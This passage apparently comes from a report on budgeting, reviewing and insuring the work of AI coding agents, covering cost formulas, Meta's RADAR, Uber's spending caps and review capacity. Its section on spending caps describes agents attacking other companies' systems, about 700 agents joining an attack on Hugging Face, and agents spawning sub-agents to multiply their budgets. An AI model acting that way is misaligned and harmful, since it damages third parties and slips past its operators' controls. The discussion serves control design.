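In *What are code reviews even for?*, Brian Houck (2026) of DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, objects that review not only finds faults but also spreads knowledge, builds shared ownership and teaches junior engineers. Houck argues that AI should take over the routine parts so that people can concentrate on judgement. Some evidence suggests that the benefits Houck describes are already shrinking. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% said that review had become less of an opportunity for mentoring, against 19% who disagreed.

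Laycock and Houck agree more than their titles suggest. Both would reserve people's attention for the changes that need it most, but they disagree mainly about where engineers should learn how a system works. Laycock has a good point that people learn more from solving a problem together than from reading the finished solution. But pairing and design sessions also take time, and a company under pressure to produce more could easily cut review without introducing them.

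Removing people from review also makes the written specification more important. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without one, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself. If a shop allows refunds for 30 days and an agent writes 60, the code may look sensible to a reviewer that never sees the rule. As with formal proofs, someone who knows the subject still has to review the specification and the tests based on it.

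Meta's RADAR system merges low-risk code changes without human review if they pass automated checks, including an AI review, and sends riskier changes to people. For some mechanical edits, engineers give one approval to the program that makes them instead of approving each edit. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Its changes needed reversing a third as often as others and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

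Those comparisons are less impressive than they look, because RADAR accepts only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In an example Meta gives, its risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change would be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, regardless of who reviewed it. Meta could test whether automated review is as good as human review by sending a random share of the eligible changes to people and comparing the results.

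It is also unclear whether having a person approve every AI verdict makes the best use of either. *AutoAnalysis* pooled experiments from 420 papers on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments cover many kinds of work besides review, but their results support giving people and AI separate jobs over having people skim everything the AI has already read.

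A company could let AI approve a narrow category of changes once people have checked a random sample of them, and keep sampling afterwards. It could also have engineers read some changes to learn how an important part of the system works, even if those changes are unlikely to contain a fault.

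## How should budgets grow with the amount of agent work?

A budget for agents' work has to cover the computing that agents use and the time that people spend checking the results. Some of that money goes on work that reviewers reject, so the most useful unit for planning is the cost per accepted result:

cost per accepted result = (agent cost + review cost) / share accepted

Suppose an agent uses $4 of computing on each task, a review takes $30 worth of a person's time, and reviewers accept 60% of the results. Each accepted result then costs $34 / 0.6, or about $57. Some improvements would save much more than others:

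| Change | Calculation | Cost per accepted result | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ($4 + $30) / 0.6 | $56.67 | |
| Halve the cost of computing | ($2 + $30) / 0.6 | $53.33 | $3.33 |
| Use tests to discard half of the unacceptable work before review | ($4 + 0.8 × $30) / 0.6 | $46.67 | $10.00 |
| Raise acceptance to 80% | ($4 + $30) / 0.8 | $42.50 | $14.17 |

If a better model raised the acceptance rate to 80%, the company could pay up to $15 per task for it, almost four times as much as before, without raising the cost per accepted result.

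Measured costs and acceptance rates vary widely. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), where agents questioned a client and then built new software, the average task cost $5.39 with GPT-6 Astra and $11.03 with Claude Fable 5.1, and the cheaper model did better. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found acceptance rates from 45% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. At $34 per attempt, an accepted result would cost $76 with Copilot and $41 with Codex. But *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) put Copilot's rate at 68%, and found that rates also varied by type of task, from 55% for performance improvements to 84% for routine chores. A company should therefore measure its own rate for each kind of work.

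It should also measure the cost of reviewing agents' work instead of using old records of people's work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review. If the $30 rose by that much, the increase would be more than the saving from halving the cost of computing.

An automatic check can be better value than a stronger model. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a checker that reported broken rules raised the cost of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 6 to 17 cents per change. With it, Sonnet repaired 90% of the faulty changes, at about 19 cents per repair. Fable 5.1 without the checker cost 91 cents per attempt.

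### Faulty work that reviewers accept

The formula still leaves out the damage from faulty work that passes review. To include it, a company can add the share of accepted results that are faulty, multiplied by the average cost of a fault. If 5% are faulty and each fault costs $500, the expected loss is $25 per accepted result and the full cost is about $82.

This term prevents a company from appearing to save money by reviewing less strictly. In the example, 100 attempts produce 60 accepted results, of which three are faulty. If reviewers accepted 80 instead, the basic cost would fall to $42.50. But if four of the extra 20 were faulty, the expected loss would rise to $43.75 and the full cost to about $86.

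*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated teams of people and agents in 432 scenarios and searched for the cheapest team in each. Herbold found no single right amount to spend on tokens when testing Jensen Huang's view that engineers should use tokens worth half their salary. At realistic speeds, the cheapest teams spent more on developers than on agents. Bugs that reached customers were the largest cost, and the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. The agents' capability mattered more than the price of tokens, because better agents needed less supervision and introduced fewer bugs. The results depend partly on what Herbold assumed a bug costs, though the scenarios covered a range of values.

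Maintenance can also turn an early saving into a loss. In *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, Shore models a team for which AI doubles both output and maintenance costs. The gain disappears after five months, and the team then gets less done than it would have without AI. A company can check whether its own maintenance is growing that fast by keeping the rework records described earlier.

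### ACEM

El-Ramly's cost model, ACEM (August 2026), covers agents' software work in more detail. It adds up three components: the tokens that models use, the time people spend on oversight, and infrastructure such as the machines on which agents run tests. The token cost is:

token cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × revision factor × context factor

The revision factor, which allows for retries, equals 1 + r × n, where r is the share of outputs that reviewers or automatic checks reject and n is the average number of retries after a rejection. If they reject 40% of all attempts, including retries, a rejected output needs 1.67 retries on average. The factor is then 1 + 0.4 × 1.67, or 1.67, and multiplying by it is the same as dividing by the 60% acceptance rate.

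The context factor accounts for the growing history that an agent rereads. For task i in a sequence of N, it equals 1 + α × i/N. If α is 0.5, the last task costs 50% more than it would without the earlier history.

To estimate the cost of oversight, ACEM multiplies the number of reviews by their length and the reviewer's hourly rate, and then adds the expected cost of rework. The number of reviews depends on the level of oversight:

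| Level | When people review | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Once per feature or larger milestone | Low-risk work by reliable agents |
| 2. Standard | Once per user story or use case | Ordinary business software |
| 3. Elevated | After every task | Complex or safety-relevant work, or less reliable agents |
| 4. Continuous | At every action the agent takes | Safety-critical or regulated work |

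El-Ramly works through two examples with assumed figures, leaving out infrastructure:

| | Simple form field, level 2 | Complex feature, level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $0.38 | $35.48 |
| Review | $5.01 | $50.00 |
| Rework | $1.50 | $67.50 |
| Total | $6.89 | $152.98 |
| Tokens as a share of the total | 5.5% | 23% |

(The paper gives the first total as $6.93.) People's time costs more than tokens in both examples, even at the lowest level of oversight.

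ACEM also lets a company start from the size measures it already uses. It multiplies function points, story points or use case points (a count based on what users do with a system) by a number of tokens per point. Story points get an extra weight for complexity. If a function point took 500,000 tokens (an invented figure), the 30-point library system described earlier would take 15 million tokens before the two factors are applied.

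El-Ramly has not yet calibrated any of these constants or tested ACEM on real projects, so it can help a company organise its own data but cannot yet produce a forecast by itself. The full version has 30 combinations of work type and complexity, and El-Ramly recommends at least three pilot tasks for each, or 90 in total. A smaller company could use five to eight broader categories, but it would have to measure them again after changing its AI model or tools.

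The conversion from size to tokens is the most doubtful part, since experts' ratings of difficulty are only weakly related to token use. El-Ramly acknowledges this and relies on calibration to show how well the conversion works. ACEM also assumes that tasks run one after another, so it does not cover agents working in parallel. It has no term for faults that reviewers miss.

### Forecasting the cost of a task

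Bai and colleagues tested whether models could predict their own token use. Each model could inspect the project and run preliminary commands, but had to produce an estimate instead of a fix. It made three predictions for each of 500 tasks. The highest correlation with actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so the best predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Every model tended to underestimate their use, especially of input tokens.

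The predictions could also be expensive. Two older versions of Sonnet spent more than twice as much on predicting a task as on doing it, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much on predicting as on doing. Such a cheap estimate can help identify tasks likely to be expensive, but it is too inaccurate for setting a fixed price.

Running a task once is more informative. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) used one trial run to scale a forecast based on other tasks and reached a correlation of 0.72, though it tested only five tasks. A trial run makes sense for work that a company will repeat many times, such as converting thousands of similar files. For other work, *TokenCast* (2026) describes a forecast that updates while the agent runs, without further calls to a model.

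Forecasts of a single task's cost are poor, so the cap on each task has to be well above the expected cost. Suppose costs follow a skewed (log-normal) distribution with a median of $3 and an average of $4. A cap of $4 would stop 35% of runs, a cap of $8 would stop 10%, and a cap of $20 would stop 0.6%.

Totals are easier to predict than individual tasks. With the same distribution, a reserve of about 15% would cover random variation in the total for 100 tasks 95% of the time, and about 1.5% would be enough for 10,000 tasks.

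But errors that affect every task do not average out, as with Cognition's estimates of human hours. If a new model uses 50% more tokens on everything, the company will overspend by 50% however many tasks it runs. The models' underestimates are also a shared error, which a company can reduce by comparing past forecasts with actual bills. Prices could change too. One engineering leader told Shore that team members were each using thousands of dollars' worth of tokens on a $200 subscription. The size of a reserve should therefore depend mainly on what could affect all the tasks at once and on how much the number of tasks could rise.

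### When to stop a run

A cap limits the loss from a stuck run, but only after the company has spent money up to the cap. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports that perfect hindsight could have saved 75% of the cost of one model's runs. About half of that saving would have come from stopping successful runs as soon as the code was correct, and the rest from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded. Neither is possible in practice, because nobody knows during a run whether the code is correct or the attempt will fail.

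The practical rule of stopping when the agent's own tests first pass saved 24 to 31% of the cost, but agents solved up to 3.9 percentage points fewer tasks. In the example above, the rule would cut the computing cost from $4 to about $3, but if acceptance fell from 60% to 56.1%, the cost per accepted result would rise from about $57 to $59. A company that spends more on review than on computing has reason to be wary of rules like this.

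Knowing when to give up on a run is also hard. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that restarting makes sense only if the new attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed within the remaining budget. Suppose a run has used $8, and another $4 would give it a 30% chance of success. If a fresh run costs $4 and has a 60% chance, the company should restart. If the fresh run would have only a 20% chance because the task is hard, the company should let the first run continue or give the task to a person. The $8 is spent either way, so it should not affect the decision.

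The clearest reason to stop is an obstacle the agent cannot remove. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives examples such as files the agent has no permission to change, and distinguishes agents that give up before trying to recover from those that persist after the evidence shows they need outside help. A good rule would allow a retry in case the fault is temporary and, if that fails, require the agent to save its work and report what it needs. Saving earlier versions is useful in any long run because agents sometimes write a correct fix and then lose it in later edits, according to evidence cited in *Termination Lag* (2026).

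### Uber's budget

Uber's experience in 2026 shows how an error shared by all tasks can make a budget run out early. The company encouraged staff to use AI coding tools as much as possible and ranked engineers by their usage (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). By April, it had spent its whole 2026 budget for Claude Code (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*). Willison (2026) is not surprised, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. More accurate forecasts for each task would not have helped much if Uber had underestimated the number of tasks.

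Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) notes that spending on one tool did not count towards the limit on another, so someone with three tools could spend $4,500 a month. The limit was generous for most people, since El-Ramly cites Anthropic's figure of $150 to $250 a month for typical use of Claude Code. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T were also capping their staff's use.

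By August, Uber had a different system. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, describes one allowance shared across all the tools that engineers use directly. They get alerts at 50, 80 and 100% of expected spending, and a manager can approve more. Medisetty, an engineer at Uber, also breaks the bill into six terms:

total cost = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

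Because the terms multiply, cutting each of the three middle ones (turns, requests and tokens) by a fifth would nearly halve the bill. Uber gave agents better information about where to find things, sent simpler work to cheaper models, and had its software shorten an agent's history once it reached 400,000 tokens. This last measure limits only how much the model rereads at a time, so a session can continue and keep costing money, although Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, calls it a cap on sessions.

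With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by 34% from its peak. Weekly requests grew 9.4-fold between February and August, and total spending was roughly stable from April. The two periods differ, so these figures do not show that requests grew ninefold at no extra cost.

They also do not show what Uber gained. In May, its president, Andrew Macdonald, said the link between AI use and useful new features "is not there yet". For its more specialised agents, Uber now tracks the cost per merged pull request and the share of changes that engineers later reverse. These two measures would be better evidence than the cost per request, but Medisetty does not publish overall figures for them.

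Lower prices do not guarantee lower bills either. Rogelberg cites a Bain & Co. finding that the cost per token halved over a year while companies' token use grew by 450%, to 5.5 times the earlier level. Together, these imply that spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level. A company should therefore base its budget on the number of accepted results it wants, rather than subtract the expected fall in prices from last year's bill.

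### The limit that review sets

More computing is useful only if people can review what it produces. If agents finish N items a week, people review a share s of them, and each review takes h hours, the reviewers need N × s × h hours. The most that agents can finish without creating a backlog is therefore:

items per week = reviewer hours / (share reviewed × hours per review)

If reviewers have 200 hours a week, check 20% of items and spend half an hour on each review, the limit is 200 / (0.2 × 0.5), or 2,000 items a week. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. At that rate, 200 hours of review a week would take 33 to 50 full-time developers.

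At $4 per item and $60 per reviewer hour, the weekly budget for 2,000 items is $8,000 for computing and $12,000 for review. If output doubles and the company still reviews 20% of items, the budget doubles to $40,000. If the company tolerates a fixed share of faults and can therefore keep its sample at 400 items, the budget rises only to $28,000.

Now suppose that agents produce 5,000 items a week. At 20%, that means 1,000 reviews, but the company has time for only 400:

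| Option | What it takes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add reviewers | 300 more hours a week | New reviewers may not know the work |
| Review a smaller share | 8% instead of 20% | More faulty items go out unchecked |
| Review faster | 12 minutes per item instead of 30 | Reviewers will probably miss more |
| Use AI reviewers | AI takes 600 of the 1,000 reviews | People must still measure what the AI misses |
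| Slow the agents down | 3,000 fewer items a week | Lost output |
| Let the queue grow | Nothing at first | After four weeks, six weeks of reviews are waiting |

Slowing agents down may sacrifice less value than it appears to, because people often give agents work they would otherwise have skipped. A company could start by dropping work that is worth less than it costs to produce and review.

The evidence on replacing human reviewers with AI is mixed. *The End of Code Review* argues that human review is no longer worthwhile, because AI reviewers leave fewer and fewer faults for people to find while people's time costs as much as ever. But *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which examined 3,109 pull requests, found that maintainers merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so AI review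 may not have caused the gap.

A company can decide whether to review a piece of work by comparing the cost of the review with the loss it is likely to prevent. If a review costs $30, the reviewer catches 80% of faults and a fault costs $500, the review is worth its cost when the chance of a fault is above 30 / (0.8 × 500), or 7.5%. If a fault costs $50,000, that threshold falls to 0.075%. *The End of Code Review* may therefore be right about routine changes but wrong about changes to a payment system.

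### Spending caps as a limit on harm

A spending cap can also limit the harm an agent does, since an agent that runs out of money cannot keep searching for a way into another company's systems. A cap works best against harm that takes a lot of computing. Deleting a database can take a single command that costs less than a cent, so a company also needs limits on what agents may delete, pay or send.

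A spending cap on each agent does not limit what many agents can do together. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they could share what they had learned. With a cap of $50 each, they could have spent $35,000 in total. Agents may also be able to start other agents. If one agent starts ten, each of those starts ten more, and every agent has its own $50 cap, the 111 agents can spend $5,550.

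To prevent this, agents started by another agent should draw on the first agent's allowance, and the company should set a total for each project and for the whole organisation. Uber's shared allowance fixes the same weakness for employees with several tools. With a shared total, one runaway agent can use up everyone's money, so it makes sense to keep the individual caps as well. A large group of agents may still cause harm many times greater than its spending.

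### Pricing and insuring losses

Companies might also insure against the losses that agents cause. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a price for each run that depends on the customer, the task and the actions in the agent's transcript. The same agent might be harmless in a test environment and very expensive in a bank's live systems. Their premium is:

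premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average claim in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ is a margin on the expected claim, and λ sets an extra charge for rare, large losses. Suppose one run in 1,000 causes a $20,000 loss, the customer bears the first $1,000, and the insurer pays at most $10,000. The expected claim is $10 per run, and the average claim in the worst 5% of runs is $200. If θ is 0.3 and λ is 0.05, the premium is 1.3 × $10 + 0.05 × $200 = $23 per run. The customer would still bear $10,000 of each such loss. Xu and colleagues consider automation worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk.

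In a simulated set of customers, the paper's method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per run compared with charging everyone the same. But the simulated losses came from rules written for the study, so this does not show that an insurer could predict real claims. On real coding runs, the risk score identified the riskier of two runs only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also acknowledges that no history of settled claims for AI agents exists yet.

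Failures that many agents share are harder to insure than independent ones. Suppose losses average $10 per run in a normal year, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty model update affects every customer and raises the average to $1,000. The expected loss is about $20 per run. If failures were independent, an insurer with a million runs could be fairly sure of paying close to the expected loss. With shared failures, it would pay about $10 per run in most years and $1,000 in a bad one, however many customers it had.

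Xu and colleagues therefore recommend handling such failures through coverage limits, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or government support. They also argue that insurers should cover only agents with a defined job and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent's past runs would be a poor guide to its next one.
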